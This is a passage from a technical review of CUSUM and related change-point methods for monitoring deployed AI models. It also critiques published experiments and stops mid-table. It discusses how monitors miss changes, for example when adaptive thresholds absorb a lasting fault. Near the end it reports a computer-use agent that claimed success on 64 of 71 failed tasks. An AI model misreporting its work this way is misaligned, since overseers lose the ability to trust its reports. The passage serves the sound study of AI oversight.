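According to SAS, a CUSUM can be designed by run length, error probability or cost. Designing by run length requires choosing an average run length (ARL), and there is little reason to choose 250 days except that it is about one working year. A cost calculation shows what that choice implies.

Suppose a model changes once every M days on average, and a false alarm is as bad as F days of undetected change, where F is much like λ in Shiryaev's problem. The long-run loss per day is then roughly F/ARL plus the average delay divided by M. For a shift of one standard deviation, this loss is lowest when the ARL is about F·M/2.

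If a real change comes every 1,000 days, or four years, an ARL of 250 is right when a false alarm does as much harm as half a day of undetected change, which is plausible for an automated shadow test. An ARL of 5,000 is right when a false alarm does as much harm as ten days of undetected change, which may be the case for a sign-off that suspends the model. If changes came every 200 days instead, the right ARL for the same sign-off would be only about 1,000, because more of the alarms would be real. The bank has to estimate M, the average time between changes, from its own history, so the ARL is only as reliable as that estimate.

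The calculation also gives every false alarm the same penalty, however early it comes. Halme and Koivunen describe an alternative for machine parts, where replacing a part just before it fails costs much less than replacing it years too soon. The same reasoning could apply to retraining a model that was about to deteriorate anyway. Shiryaev's rule raises an alarm when the probability of a change is high enough, and under some conditions it is also optimal when earlier false alarms carry larger penalties.

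Each day of delay may also do more damage than the last if an error feeds into later decisions. Halme and Koivunen report a result by H. Vincent Poor for delay penalties that grow by a constant factor, β, with each reading. The optimal detector is then a slightly modified CUSUM that adds ln β to every log-likelihood ratio. If the penalty grows by 10% a day, ln β is about 0.095, so for a shift of one standard deviation the reference value falls from 0.5 to about 0.405. Keeping the ARL at 250 requires a threshold of about 4.35. The average delay hardly changes, at 7.9 days instead of 7.8, but very long delays, which are the most damaging under this penalty, become less likely.

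## Unknown baselines, dependent data and alternative detectors

The thresholds calculated so far are correct only if the hospital knows the exact mean and scatter of its normal readings and the readings are independent of each other. Neither condition usually holds for a deployed model. Medicine adds a further problem, because a model's warnings can change the outcomes that staff use to judge it.

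### Estimating the baseline

A hospital has to estimate its normal error rate from a limited number of days. The average of 100 readings has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, and the hospital cannot tell whether its estimate is too low or too high. If the estimate is 0.1 too low, every later reading looks 0.1 too high, and Siegmund's formula gives an ARL of about 140 instead of 250. If it is 0.1 too high, the ARL is about 470.

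The table gives the true ARL when the estimated mean is one standard error too low or too high. The thresholds are from the earlier example, with planned ARLs of 250 for Tier 2 and 5,000 for Tier 3. About a third of deployments would have an error larger than one standard error.

| Baseline | True ARL, Tier 2 | True ARL, Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 readings | 82 to 930 | 580 to 58,000 |
| 100 readings | 140 to 470 | 1,600 to 17,000 |
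| 400 readings | 190 to 340 | 2,800 to 9,000 |

Tier 3 is affected more because an error in the mean has a larger effect at a high threshold. The detection delay changes much less. With a baseline of 100 days, a shift of one standard deviation takes 6.7 to 9.1 days to reach Tier 2. Errors in the estimated standard deviation widen the range further. If the hospital underestimates it by 7%, a typical error with 100 readings, the Tier 2 ARL falls from 250 to about 160.

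Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, simulated the effect for models that predict patient risk. They used the first m patients as a baseline, monitored up to patient 4m, and aimed for a 10% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. The false-alarm rate exceeded 10% with short baselines and approached 10% as m grew. Their limits already allowed for uncertainty in the baseline, but that allowance is an approximation that is reliable only when the baseline is long.

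They set the limits by a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted baseline. For each new patient, the computer draws outcomes from the probabilities implied by the current estimate and updates the chart statistic in each of many simulated histories. It then sets the limit so that a scheduled share of the histories crosses it at that patient. The shares add up to 10% by the end of monitoring.

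In 2013, Gandy and Kvaløy proposed a more cautious use of the bootstrap. Their method draws many alternative baselines from the real one to see how wrong the estimates could be, then chooses a threshold that gives the required ARL in, say, 90% of deployments. In the hospital example with a 100-day baseline, allowing for errors in the mean alone would raise h1 from 3.71 to about 4.6. The typical delay would grow from 7.8 days to 9.6, a modest increase for a hospital that cannot wait another year for a longer baseline.

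A threshold can also be too low because it was set from too few simulated runs. In *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production*, Tadj (2026) ran a CUSUM on each sensor of a simulated plant, aiming for alarms in only 1% of normal ten-hour runs. Tadj set the thresholds for two sensor configurations from 1,000 simulated runs each. On 7,000 runs, 6,000 of them new, the false-alarm rates were 1.5% and 1.6%.

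With a 1% target, only about ten of the 1,000 runs determine the threshold, and a count of ten easily varies by a third. Tadj's first threshold was 8.5, with a 95% interval from 8.0 to 8.8. An organisation would need about 10,000 runs to bring random variation down to a tenth of the target rate. An average run length is easier to estimate, because every run ends in an alarm and so adds to the average. The error also compounds in use. Tadj puts the false-alarm rate at 3.6% a day instead of the intended 2.4%, which would raise the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days from about 52% to 67%.

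### Correlated and seasonal readings

Consecutive readings often resemble each other. If an outbreak makes patients harder to classify on Monday, it will probably still do so on Tuesday. High readings then come in runs, which a CUSUM responds to, even when the model is sound.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the hospital updates its CUSUM every morning and evening but has only one set of checked cases a day, so each reading enters the sum twice. With k = 0.5 and h = 3.71, the ARL falls from 250 readings to about 65. The staff then get a false alarm about every 33 days on average, instead of every 125 days as they expect.

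Johnson and Bagshaw analysed correlation that fades gradually between readings in 1974. Suppose each reading retains a share φ of the previous reading's deviation from the mean. Over long periods, the sum then varies as if the readings were independent but had (1 + φ)/(1 - φ) times the variance. This factor is 1.67 for φ = 0.25 and 3 for φ = 0.5. Raising the threshold h by a given amount therefore reduces false alarms less than it would for independent readings. With k = 0.5, making false alarms ten times rarer requires raising h by about 2.3 for independent readings, 3.8 for φ = 0.25 and 6.9 for φ = 0.5.

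The usual remedy is to predict each reading from earlier ones and run the CUSUM on the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted readings. If the prediction rule is right, the residuals are independent and the ordinary thresholds apply. However, the predictions also adjust to a real change, which makes it harder to detect. With φ = 0.5, the first residual after a lasting shift contains the whole shift, but later residuals contain only half of it. A shift of one standard deviation in the readings then becomes a shift of 0.58 standard deviations in the residuals.

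A CUSUM designed for that smaller shift takes about 16 readings to detect it at an ARL of 250, compared with 7.8 for independent readings. Keeping the raw readings and raising the threshold gives a similar delay when the ARL is long. Neither method can avoid the extra delay, because correlated readings contain less evidence about a change in the mean.

Seasonal variation can cause false alarms and delay detection. Suppose the normal error rate is half a standard deviation above its yearly average in winter and half below it in summer. In winter the mean equals k, so the ARL falls to about 24 days and the hospital gets two or three false alarms in a 60-day season. In summer a real shift of one standard deviation also takes about 24 days to detect, three times as long as planned. Subtracting the expected value for the season solves this, but the baseline then has to cover at least a year, and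 one unusual winter could still distort it.

### When a model changes the outcomes

A warning of high risk can prevent the event it predicts. TREWS, a hospital system that estimates the risk of septic shock, makes clinicians more likely to give antibiotics to the patients it flags. If the treatment prevents septic shock, the prediction looks wrong. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) call this effect performativity and adapt CUSUM to it in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*.

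Judging the model only on patients who received standard care is the simplest way to exclude outcomes altered by extra treatment, but it can produce false alarms because the model influences who those patients are. Suppose 100 patients have a true risk of 40% and another 100 have a risk of 10%, and the model predicts both correctly. If nobody receives extra treatment, the expected event rate is 25%. If clinicians come to trust the model and give extra treatment to 80 of the high-risk patients, the expected rate among the 120 who still receive standard care is 15%. A chart of the overall rate in standard-care patients would show this large drop even though the model had not changed.

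Within each risk group, the untreated patients still have the event at the predicted rate. Feng and colleagues therefore monitor calibration at each level of predicted risk, using only untreated patients. They prove that a monitoring team can then ignore how clinicians choose whom to treat if one of two assumptions holds.

The first assumption, conditional exchangeability, is that treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk would have fared equally well under standard care. This fails if clinicians notice that a patient is frail and treat the patient for it, but the records do not mention frailty. The team can add other factors to the comparison only if they are recorded. The second assumption, time-constant selection bias, allows for unrecorded factors as long as their effect stays the same over time. For example, if untreated patients in the 40% group always have the event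 10 percentage points less often than the whole group would, a change in the model's accuracy still appears as a change from 30%.

Each untreated patient contributes a score to the chart. In the simplest case, the score is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) minus the probability expected from earlier data. A patient with an expected risk of 30% adds 0.7 if the event happens and -0.3 if it does not. For every possible starting patient, the method adds up the scores from that patient to the present, then takes the total furthest from zero. It subtracts no reference value, so the totals tend to get further from zero over time even if nothing changes, and the bootstrap limits have to rise too.

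In the simulations, this CUSUM detected changes more often than the alternatives, except when clinicians relied heavily on the model. In that setting a Bayesian method did about as well, but Feng and colleagues report in the 2022 preprint that it took hours to run, while the CUSUM took seconds. Another CUSUM, which gave extra weight to untreated patients who resembled treated ones, never detected the change in that setting, even though the researchers supplied it with the true treatment probabilities. Clinicians were treating almost every high-risk patient, so there were hardly any untreated ones to weight.

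In the preprint's simulations, heavy reliance on the model made little difference to the detection delay when predictions deteriorated for both low-risk and high-risk patients, because many untreated low-risk patients remained. The delay grew substantially when the deterioration was greatest among high-risk patients. One remedy cited in the preprint is to withhold the model's recommendation for some randomly chosen patients, where that is ethical. The chance of detection dropped by 30% in simulations where the second assumption failed because clinicians began to give more weight to an unrecorded factor just as the model deteriorated.

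Retraining can prevent or delay alarms. After a small change, a model that kept learning often recalibrated itself before the evidence reached the alarm limit, and fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm. This is welcome, since a repaired model needs no alarm. After a large change, retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 patients without repairing the model in that time, so more patients receive poor predictions before anyone investigates.

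Feng and colleagues then applied the method to 2,434 patient records from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, used 200 patients as a baseline, and started monitoring in mid-December 2019. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020. According to the preprint, the statistic had been climbing since May. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the department had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs, so a real deterioration is plausible. But the researchers allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm and had no independent record of when the model deteriorated. The case is therefore stronger evidence that the method can run on hospital data than of how quickly it detects a change.

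### Thresholds that adapt during operation

A hospital could adjust the threshold until alarms come at the desired rate, instead of estimating it in advance. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes this for large groups of interacting AI agents. A CUSUM tracks signs of trouble, such as growing inequality in the agents' rewards. The tiered responses begin with a penalty for the agents most responsible, followed by a patch that restricts what an agent may do, and finally limits on communication between agents.

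After each reading, the algorithm changes the threshold by the rule

h_{t+1} = h_t + η_t(a_t - α)

where a_t is 1 if the reading raised an alarm and 0 if it did not, and α is the intended share of readings that raise alarms. The step size η_t is t^(-0.6), so adjustments become smaller over time. With α = 0.05, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.95η_t and a quiet reading lowers it by 0.05η_t. The two balance when one reading in 20 raises an alarm, which agrees with the paper's claim that the long-run false-alarm rate is α.

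The theorem behind this claim replaces a_t with an indicator that equals 1 when there is *no* alarm, which reverses the sign of the adjustment. The proof in the appendix has the same reversed sign. Under this rule, a detector that rarely raises alarms would keep raising its threshold, by about 36 in the first 1,000 readings at α = 0.05, and would soon stop raising alarms. One that started with too low a threshold would lower it until every reading raised an alarm. The algorithm is the version to implement, because the theorem does not hold for the rule it states.

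Even with the correct rule, an α of 0.05 means a false alarm every 20 readings on average, and an ARL of 250 would require an α of 0.004. More seriously, the rule cannot distinguish false alarms from real ones. After a lasting change, alarms become more frequent, so the rule raises the threshold until they return to the intended rate, even though the fault remains.

Suppose normally distributed readings shift by one standard deviation at step 200 of a 2,000-step run, after the threshold has settled at α = 0.05. With k = 0.5, about 30% of readings would raise an alarm at first, but only about 10% by the end. The first alarm would still come quickly. The danger is greater for a slow change and for tiers that depend on repeated alarms, such as Alqithami's second tier, which applies to agents that have already received two penalties within 100 seconds.

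Alqithami tested the system by making 5% or 10% of the agents misbehave from step 200. The median detection delay was 71 steps (interquartile range 39 to 177). The theoretical part of the paper instead cites a median of nine steps as confirmation of the theory, so the reported experiments do not support that comparison.

An organisation that wants an adaptive threshold could adapt it using only periods that staff have confirmed as normal, and freeze it from each alarm until the review ends. It could also keep a second CUSUM with a fixed threshold for the highest tier.

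### E-detectors

Other methods control false alarms even when the distribution of the readings is unknown. The simplest reduces each reading to a sign. For example, the hospital could record only whether each day's error rate is above its usual median. The chance of that is one half whatever the shape of the distribution, so the same threshold works in every case. But this discards the size of each reading. For normally distributed readings and a shift of one standard deviation, a sign provides about half as much evidence as the full reading, so detection takes about twice as long when false alarms are rare.

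Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed a framework that keeps the size. It treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the hospital's specification says that at most 8% of the model's outputs are wrong. Let y be 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one. Each checked output multiplies the stake by

L = 1 + λ(y - 0.08)

where λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 1.087, a wrong output doubles the stake and a correct one multiplies it by 0.913. If the error rate is 8%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and if it is lower, the average is below 1. The bet can make a profit in the long run only if the error rate is above 8%. The same formula works for any score between 0 and 1, such as a rating from an AI judge, when the specification limits its mean.

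Because the change point is unknown, the detector places a new stake of 1 before every reading. It can add up all the stakes, as the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure does, or follow the CUSUM and keep only the largest:

- Sum of the stakes: M_t = L_t(M_{t-1} + 1)
- Largest stake: M_t = L_t·max(M_{t-1}, 1)

The detector raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, which makes the ARL at least 1/α for the same reason as with Shiryaev-Roberts. While nothing has changed, the sum grows by at most 1 per reading on average, so its average value at the alarm, which is at least 1/α, cannot exceed the ARL. For α = 0.004, the alarm threshold and the lower bound on the ARL are both 250. The guarantee also covers the version that uses the largest stake, because the largest stake never exceeds the sum.

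The argument uses neither a formula for the distribution nor a large-sample approximation. It also doesn't require the readings to be independent, but the average multiplier must be at most 1 *given the earlier readings*. If an outbreak raises the expected error rate to 10% for a week, the average multiplier exceeds 1 that week and the guarantee fails, even though the yearly average error rate is still 8%.

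The best λ depends on the size of the change, which the hospital doesn't know. The hospital can instead divide its stake among several values of λ and add up the results. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that such a mixture is still an e-detector, so the ARL guarantee still holds. The number of values needed depends on the threshold and on the gap between normal and changed behavior. Dividing the stake into ten equal shares delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by up to five days.

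The guarantee is also conservative, which slows detection. For an ARL of 250 days, the hospital would multiply each day's 400 results together and place one new stake a day. It would take about 11 days to detect a rise from 8% to 9.4%, compared with 7.8 for a CUSUM with an exactly calibrated threshold. If the hospital placed a new stake before every case, the same guarantee would require a threshold of 100,000 instead of 250, and detection would take about 23 days.

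E-detectors require a known limit on the normal mean instead of a known distribution. A specification can supply that limit, but a hospital that estimates it from a short baseline faces the earlier problem again. The hospital could set the limit at 8.5% instead of 8% to be safe, but the detector would then take about 27 days to detect the rise to 9.4% and could not reliably detect a rise to 8.4%. Any monitor based on a model's outputs has a smallest change it can detect, which is why Nagaraj pairs such monitoring with periodic audits.

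### Conformal test martingales

Conformal test martingales don't require a limit on the mean. They assume only that normal cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. A martingale is a running total that neither rises nor falls on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

The detector first scores how unusual each new case is, for example by the size of the model's error. The p-value is the share of all cases so far, including the new one, that are at least as unusual, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, whatever the distribution of the scores. The detector bets that small p-values will become more common. It might multiply its stake by 1.5 when the p-value is below one half and by 0.5 otherwise, which leaves the stake unchanged on average while the cases remain exchangeable.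 The organisation can combine these multipliers as it would an e-detector's, with the same ARL guarantee.

The weakness is that changed cases soon join the comparison set. With a baseline of 100 cases, they make up half the set once 100 of them have arrived. They no longer look unusual, and the evidence of a change stops growing, much as it does with an adaptive threshold. Comparing new cases only with a fixed baseline avoids this but brings back the uncertainty of a short baseline. Seasonal or correlated data also violate exchangeability, so the detector may raise an alarm over a seasonal pattern.

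For deployed AI, an ordinary conformal martingale is often too sensitive, because any change in the inputs can trigger an alarm. If a hospital begins to treat older patients, the detector may raise an alarm even though the model still predicts their outcomes well. WATCH, a 2025 method by Prinster and colleagues, weights earlier cases to resemble the current inputs, which lets it adapt to mild changes in them. It aims to raise an alarm only when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes or when the inputs are unlike anything seen before. The weights depend on estimates of how the inputs have changed, so the false-alarm guarantee does too.

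### An ARL or a bound on ever raising a false alarm

A detector with an ARL of 250 will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Betting methods can also give a stronger guarantee, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20, however long the game lasts. A detector that places a single stake of 1 at the start and raises an alarm when that stake has grown to 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

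A single stake is a poor way to detect a late change, though. It keeps shrinking while nothing changes, as a CUSUM would without its floor at zero, so the evidence from a real shift would first have to make up the loss.

The detector can instead divide its stake among all possible starting days, as in the Dandapanthula and Ramdas weighting described earlier. If day j receives a share of 1/(j(j + 1)), the shares add up to 1 and the 5% bound holds. A shift of one standard deviation then takes about 28 days to detect if it begins on day 250, and about 37 days if it begins on day 2,500.

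Other weightings can slow this growth but not stop it. A detector with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm has an infinite ARL, and Lorden's lower bound on the delay, (ln γ)/D, grows without limit as the ARL, γ, increases. A hospital that instead accepts about a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, as with Tier 3's ARL of 5,000, can detect the same shift in 13.7 days.

Limiting the chance of a false alarm over a fixed period is a reasonable compromise for a model that is regularly reapproved. Feng and colleagues use such a limit, and they suggest conformal methods for extending their approach to monitoring with no end date. But the limit covers only one period. A hospital that allows a 10% chance of a false alarm in each review period and restarts monitoring after every review has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm over five periods, if the periods are independent.

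## Experiments with deliberately introduced changes

When a hospital's CUSUM chart raises an alarm, nobody knows for certain when the model changed, or whether it changed at all. By introducing a change at a known time, researchers can count false alarms, measure delays and record a miss when a run ends without an alarm. Lorden's theory has no misses because it assumes the detector runs until it raises an alarm, whereas experimental runs are finite.

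Alarms are hard to interpret when no change has been deliberately introduced, as one study shows. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) used stored chest X-rays from two NHS hospital trusts to simulate monitoring two commercial AI products. For each abnormality a product can report, they used baseline cases to estimate the probability of a positive output given the patient's age and sex. A CUSUM then added a log-likelihood ratio for each X-ray, comparing the expected odds of a positive output with twice those odds.

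If a patient's expected probability is 10%, a positive output adds ln(2/1.1), or 0.60, and a negative one subtracts 0.10. At 40%, a positive output adds 0.36 and a negative one subtracts 0.34. The sum therefore doesn't climb merely because the hospital starts to see older patients. A second chart tested for halved odds.

Luis and colleagues set each threshold using 5,000 simulated runs without a change, so that each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study. The products' outputs remained stable for most abnormalities, and the charts raised few alarms, but nobody can say whether those alarms were real. A product that reports ten abnormalities would need 20 charts, which would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if they were independent. Neither vendor updated its product during the study, which makes false alarms more plausible, but the patients or the images could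 still have changed.

The study is better evidence that such charts can run inside a hospital, with only summary results leaving the site. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second trust's data too late, so the CUSUM results cover one trust. A detector with an average delay of several weeks needs raw data to be kept for longer, or the data from the time of the change will be gone when people investigate an alarm.

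### Delay and the size of the planted change

Nagaraj introduced a steady drift in the small classifier described earlier. From step 50, every update moved the weights by an extra fixed amount in a direction that affects the outputs. The CUSUM raised its alarm 7 steps after the change when the extra amount was 0.02 per step, 1 step after for 0.05, and immediately for 0.10. The direction mattered because adding the same amount to the scores of all three categories would have left their probabilities unchanged and the divergence at zero.

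These changes were easy to detect. The reference value k was about 0.000048, the 95th percentile of normal divergence, and the threshold h1 was 0.005, about 100 times larger. The smallest drift reached h1 in eight readings, so it must have produced a divergence of around 0.0007 per reading, or about 15 times k. The largest drift passed the threshold with a single reading, so that reading must have been more than 100 times k.

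A slower drift would have been a harder test. Divergence grows roughly with the square of the step, so a drift of 0.005 per step would add less than 0.00005 to each reading and take more than 100 steps to reach h1. Before anyone tested the model, its weights would have moved at least 0.5 from the approved version, compared with 0.16 when the drift of 0.02 raised its alarm.

The quiet streams raised no false alarms, but that result applies only to this high k and not to the mean that Nagaraj describes elsewhere. Nagaraj reports one delay for each drift size, with no measure of how much it varies. The simulation tested only h1, so it provides no evidence about the second threshold, the time between tiers or what should happen to the sum after an alarm.

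The reported alarm time is also inconsistent. The text puts the change at step 50 and the alarm after it, but the figure caption puts the alarm at step 1. If the caption counts from the start of the run, that would be a false alarm 49 steps before the change. The caption may instead count from the change point, which would match the delay for the middle drift. It may also be left over from an earlier version, since Nagaraj warns that a CUSUM on the weights' distance from the approved region would raise an alarm at step 1 whether or not the model was drifting.

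Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, a group based mainly at the US Food and Drug Administration, ran a more thorough set of tests in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*. They introduced a drop in a model's daily performance from 0.86 to 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and repeated each test 1,000 times. One version used readings drawn from a normal distribution. In the other, each reading was the area under the ROC curve (AUC) of a small neural network whose input data changed on a known day. Both used a two-sided CUSUM, with h and k expressed in standard deviations.

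| h | k | Delay in days, normal readings | Days between false alarms, normal readings | Delay in days, AUC | Days between false alarms, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 26.5 | 404 | 25.7 | 468 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 37.2 | 1,251 | 39.4 | 474 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 184 | 8,197 | 160 | 1,038 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 424 | 62,519 | 387 | 9,935 |

The delays agree with theory to within about 10%, but many are much longer than necessary. The planted fall is 0.6 standard deviations, so the usual rule would set k at 0.3, whereas a k of 1.0 suits a change more than three times as large. Siegmund's formula suggests that k = 0.3 and h = 12.2 would give one false alarm per 8,197 days, as in the third row, and detect the fall in about 39 days instead of 184.

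The false-alarm figures are the more important result for anyone who calculates thresholds from a formula. In the last two rows, false alarms were six to eight times as frequent for the AUC as for normal readings at the same settings. In the first two rows, raising h from 4 to 5 tripled the time between false alarms for normal readings but hardly changed it for the AUC. Prathapan and colleagues do not explain the difference, but occasional extreme AUC values or errors in the baseline could cause it. The formula predicted the delay well for a realistic performance measure but predicted the false-alarm rate badly, so an organisation should check that rate on its own data.

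Their third test used real mammograms from the Emory Breast Imaging Dataset and a model that had won a breast cancer detection competition. All the exams were free of cancer, so the researchers measured daily specificity, the share of exams that the model correctly left unflagged. The model processed 100 exams a day for 60 days. For the next 60 days, the researchers applied a noise-removing filter to the images, as a clinic might do after changing its software.

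Specificity changed by about 1.6 standard deviations. With k = 0.5, the average detection delay was 3.1 days at h = 4, with one false alarm per 285 days, and 4.1 days at h = 5, with one per 990 days. The false-alarm rates for stricter settings are less certain. For example, the reported 14,979 days between false alarms at h = 4 and k = 1 corresponds to only about four alarms in 60,000 quiet days.

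Each of the 1,000 repetitions used 12,000 of the same 12,800 exams in a new random order. Shuffling removes the effects of seasons, outbreaks and other links between one day and the next, so these false-alarm rates are probably lower than a hospital would see.

### Errors that cluster in one population

In Nagaraj's simulation, every planted drift triggered an alarm, and no stream without drift did. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) report a less flattering and therefore more useful test in *KAISEN*. They created synthetic patients for 16 diseases and trained models to predict each disease. They did this with three random seeds (starting values for the random number generator), each producing a different population, for a total of 48 runs.

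The CUSUM monitored fairness between patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, and patients with commercial insurance. Each reading covered a window of 1,200 patients and recorded the larger of two gaps between the groups, one in the share of sick patients the model flagged and the other in the share of healthy patients it flagged. Each run had eight baseline windows, 12 more windows without a change, and 20 windows after the researchers lowered the scores of uninsured and Medicaid patients so that the model missed more of those who were sick.

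The reference value was 0.005. The adaptive threshold was 4, 6 or 8 times the standard deviation of each run's baseline. The table's fifth column is an illustrative calculation that gives each missed run a delay of 20 windows, the shortest possible. Delays and ARLs are in windows.

| Threshold | Shifts detected | False alarms | Mean delay, detected runs | Mean delay, all runs | Reported ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
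| 4 | 41 of 48 | 59 | 1.46 | at least 4.2 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 27 | 2.50 | at least 5.4 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 11 | 2.87 | at least 6.4 | 52 |

Roy and colleagues point out that the average delay among detected runs understates how much a strict threshold slows detection, because a run the threshold misses drops out of the average instead of counting as a very long delay. At the middle threshold, the average delay is 2.5 windows, so a degraded model scores about 3,000 patients before the alarm. Counting the missed runs raises that figure to at least 6,500.

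The reported ARL also has a different meaning from the one used so far. It is 21, which is the 576 quiet windows in the 48 runs divided by 27 false alarms. But all 27 alarms came from five runs with a total of 60 quiet windows. A sum that restarted at zero after each alarm would be very unlikely to cross such a high threshold in almost every second window, so the count probably includes every window in which the sum stayed above the threshold. Counting only the first alarm in each run gives an ARL of about 100 windows or slightly more.

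The errors varied much more with the synthetic population than with the disease. Of the 16 shifts for each seed, the detector missed none for seed 37, one for seed 11 and seven for seed 23. All 27 false alarms came from seed 37. No single population showed the apparent trade-off between misses and false alarms in the average over all three seeds.

Roy and colleagues trace this to the baselines. Seed 23 had the noisiest baseline, with an average standard deviation of 0.054, compared with 0.048 for seed 11. The adaptive rule therefore gave it a higher threshold, 0.33 instead of 0.29, in the population where the shift was hardest to see. The rule was meant to prevent false alarms in noisy data, and it did, but it also reduced detection. Seed 37 had a lower and more variable baseline mean, which made later normal readings more likely to look high.

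Error in the baseline mean probably matters more than this explanation suggests. With a standard deviation of about 0.05, the average of eight windows has a standard error of about 0.018, more than three times k. If the baseline estimate is too low by that amount, the sum grows by an average of 0.013 per window even when nothing has changed, and it reaches a threshold of 0.31 after about 24 windows. Random variation can make it cross the threshold sooner, within the 12 quiet windows. This would explain why all the false alarms came from a few runs.

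The threshold also cannot explain most of the misses. At the lowest setting, seed 23's threshold would have averaged about 0.22, below the 0.29 at which seed 11 detected 15 of 16 shifts, yet seven of seed 23's runs raised no alarm. A sum stays below 0.22 for 20 windows only if the readings average no more than about 0.016 above the estimated normal gap. In those runs, either the baseline estimate was much too high or the planted change hardly widened the measured gap. A lower threshold would have helped little in either case.

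Roy and colleagues advise first choosing a target average run length, then setting the threshold using change-free data from the population where the model will be used, and repeating this when the population changes. They recommend no default threshold. A hospital that bought a fairness monitor tuned elsewhere could get false alarms like those in seed 37 or misses like those in seed 23, and it could not tell which from a vendor's average over many hospitals.

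### Signals that improve while a model gets worse

The filter in the mammogram experiment raised specificity from 83.7% to 87.6%. This increase does not show that the model improved, because a filter that made the model less likely to flag any exam would also raise specificity, even if it caused the model to miss more cancers. The researchers could not monitor sensitivity, the share of cancers that the model finds, because the dataset contained too few cancers. The chart raised an alarm only because it was two-sided, so it monitored for both increases and decreases in specificity. A clinic that monitored only for decreases would have had no warning that its images had changed.

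Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, gives a clearer case, in which most of the monitored signals improved during a known deterioration. Kakati trained encoders, models that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The training was self-supervised, meaning it used no labels. Because Kakati generated the images from three known factors, he or she could test at each stage of training how well those factors could be read from the encoder's output. In nine of ten runs at the default settings, readability rose and then fell sharply.

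Kakati did not introduce the decline deliberately, since it arose during training, but the readability tests showed when it occurred. The experiment is therefore a known-answer test of whether signals available without labels would have given a warning. Kakati tracked eleven signals, including the training loss and several statistics of the encoder's output, and ran CUSUM, EWMA and Page-Hinkley on each. Page-Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, keeps a running total and raises an alarm when the total has moved far enough from its earlier lowest or highest point.

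The results were poor. The best combinations of signal, method and calibration raised an alarm within ten epochs (passes through the training data) of the onset in only nine of 26 declines. They also raised alarms in two to seven of the 13 runs without a decline. The training loss gave at most four timely alarms. None of the three methods made up for the weak signals. Even the figure of nine overstates performance, because Kakati picked the best results afterwards from about 160 combinations.

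A change-point method can detect a departure from the usual trend in either direction, but it had little to detect here, mainly because most signals kept improving through the decline. On eight of the eleven signals, the declining runs scored better than the others at every checkpoint after the onset.

The conditions were also demanding. After the first 20 epochs, Kakati saved a checkpoint only every ten epochs, so a timely alarm had to come at the checkpoint where the decline began or an adjacent one. A CUSUM that needs eight readings would have taken 80 epochs to raise an alarm. Kakati set each threshold 10% above the highest value reached in a handful of control runs and claims no particular false-alarm rate. The control runs used images with a different distribution of shapes. More frequent readings and a better baseline might improve detection, and Kakati accepts that other methods may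 detect the decline from these signals.

A mistake in the experiment suggests that the choice of signal matters most. One of the eleven signals, LiDAR, compares groups of related images. Kakati first built the groups wrongly, so that the images in a group shared the same energy, one of the three factors, but each had a new shape. With these groups and thresholds based on the control runs, CUSUM and EWMA flagged 23 to 25 of the 26 declines in time, with at most one false alarm in the 13 other runs. With the intended groups and the same encoders, the same charts flagged at most one decline.

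Nobody could use the accidental version on ordinary images, because building the groups requires knowing the factors in advance. It also rose during the decline, and its users would normally take a rise as a sign of progress. In a tiered scheme, an unexpected improvement should therefore trigger the same Tier 2 tests as a deterioration, and those tests should measure a different quantity from the one that triggered the alarm.

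### Calling for help during a task

A fast, accurate detector does not necessarily improve outcomes. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested the response to the alarm as well as the alarm itself. The study monitored a computer-use agent, an AI system that operates a desktop computer by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. The agent attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a standard benchmark, and fully solved 290. It claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 failed tasks, so its own reports were a poor guide to when it needed help.

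The failures were natural, but the benchmark's automatic scoring showed which runs had failed. The detector, also called CURA, combines six signals at each step:

- how often the agent's written reasoning includes phrases such as "not working"
- how unusual the step's timing and length are compared with successful runs
- how far the next screen differs from a prediction
- the amount of text the agent produces
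- how its time is spread over different screens
- how new the current screen is

It standardises the signals, adds them up and feeds the total into a CUSUM with k = 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues control false alarms by limiting the share of successful runs that ever raise one. An ARL would be a poor measure here because each task ends within 100 steps. They begin with a very strict threshold and lower it in stages. At each stage they count the alarms in a set of held-out successful runs, and continue only while the count rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above the limit. The method needs no examples of failure, but it needs at least 29 successful runs for a 10% limit and 299 for a 1% limit, even if none of them raises an alarm.

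To test whether the six signals justified the added complexity, Kumar and colleagues compared CURA with two simpler triggers, a CUSUM on the amount of text alone and an alarm after a fixed number of steps. The table shows the share of failures each trigger detected at three limits on false alarms.

| False-alarm limit | CURA | CUSUM on text alone | Fixed number of steps |
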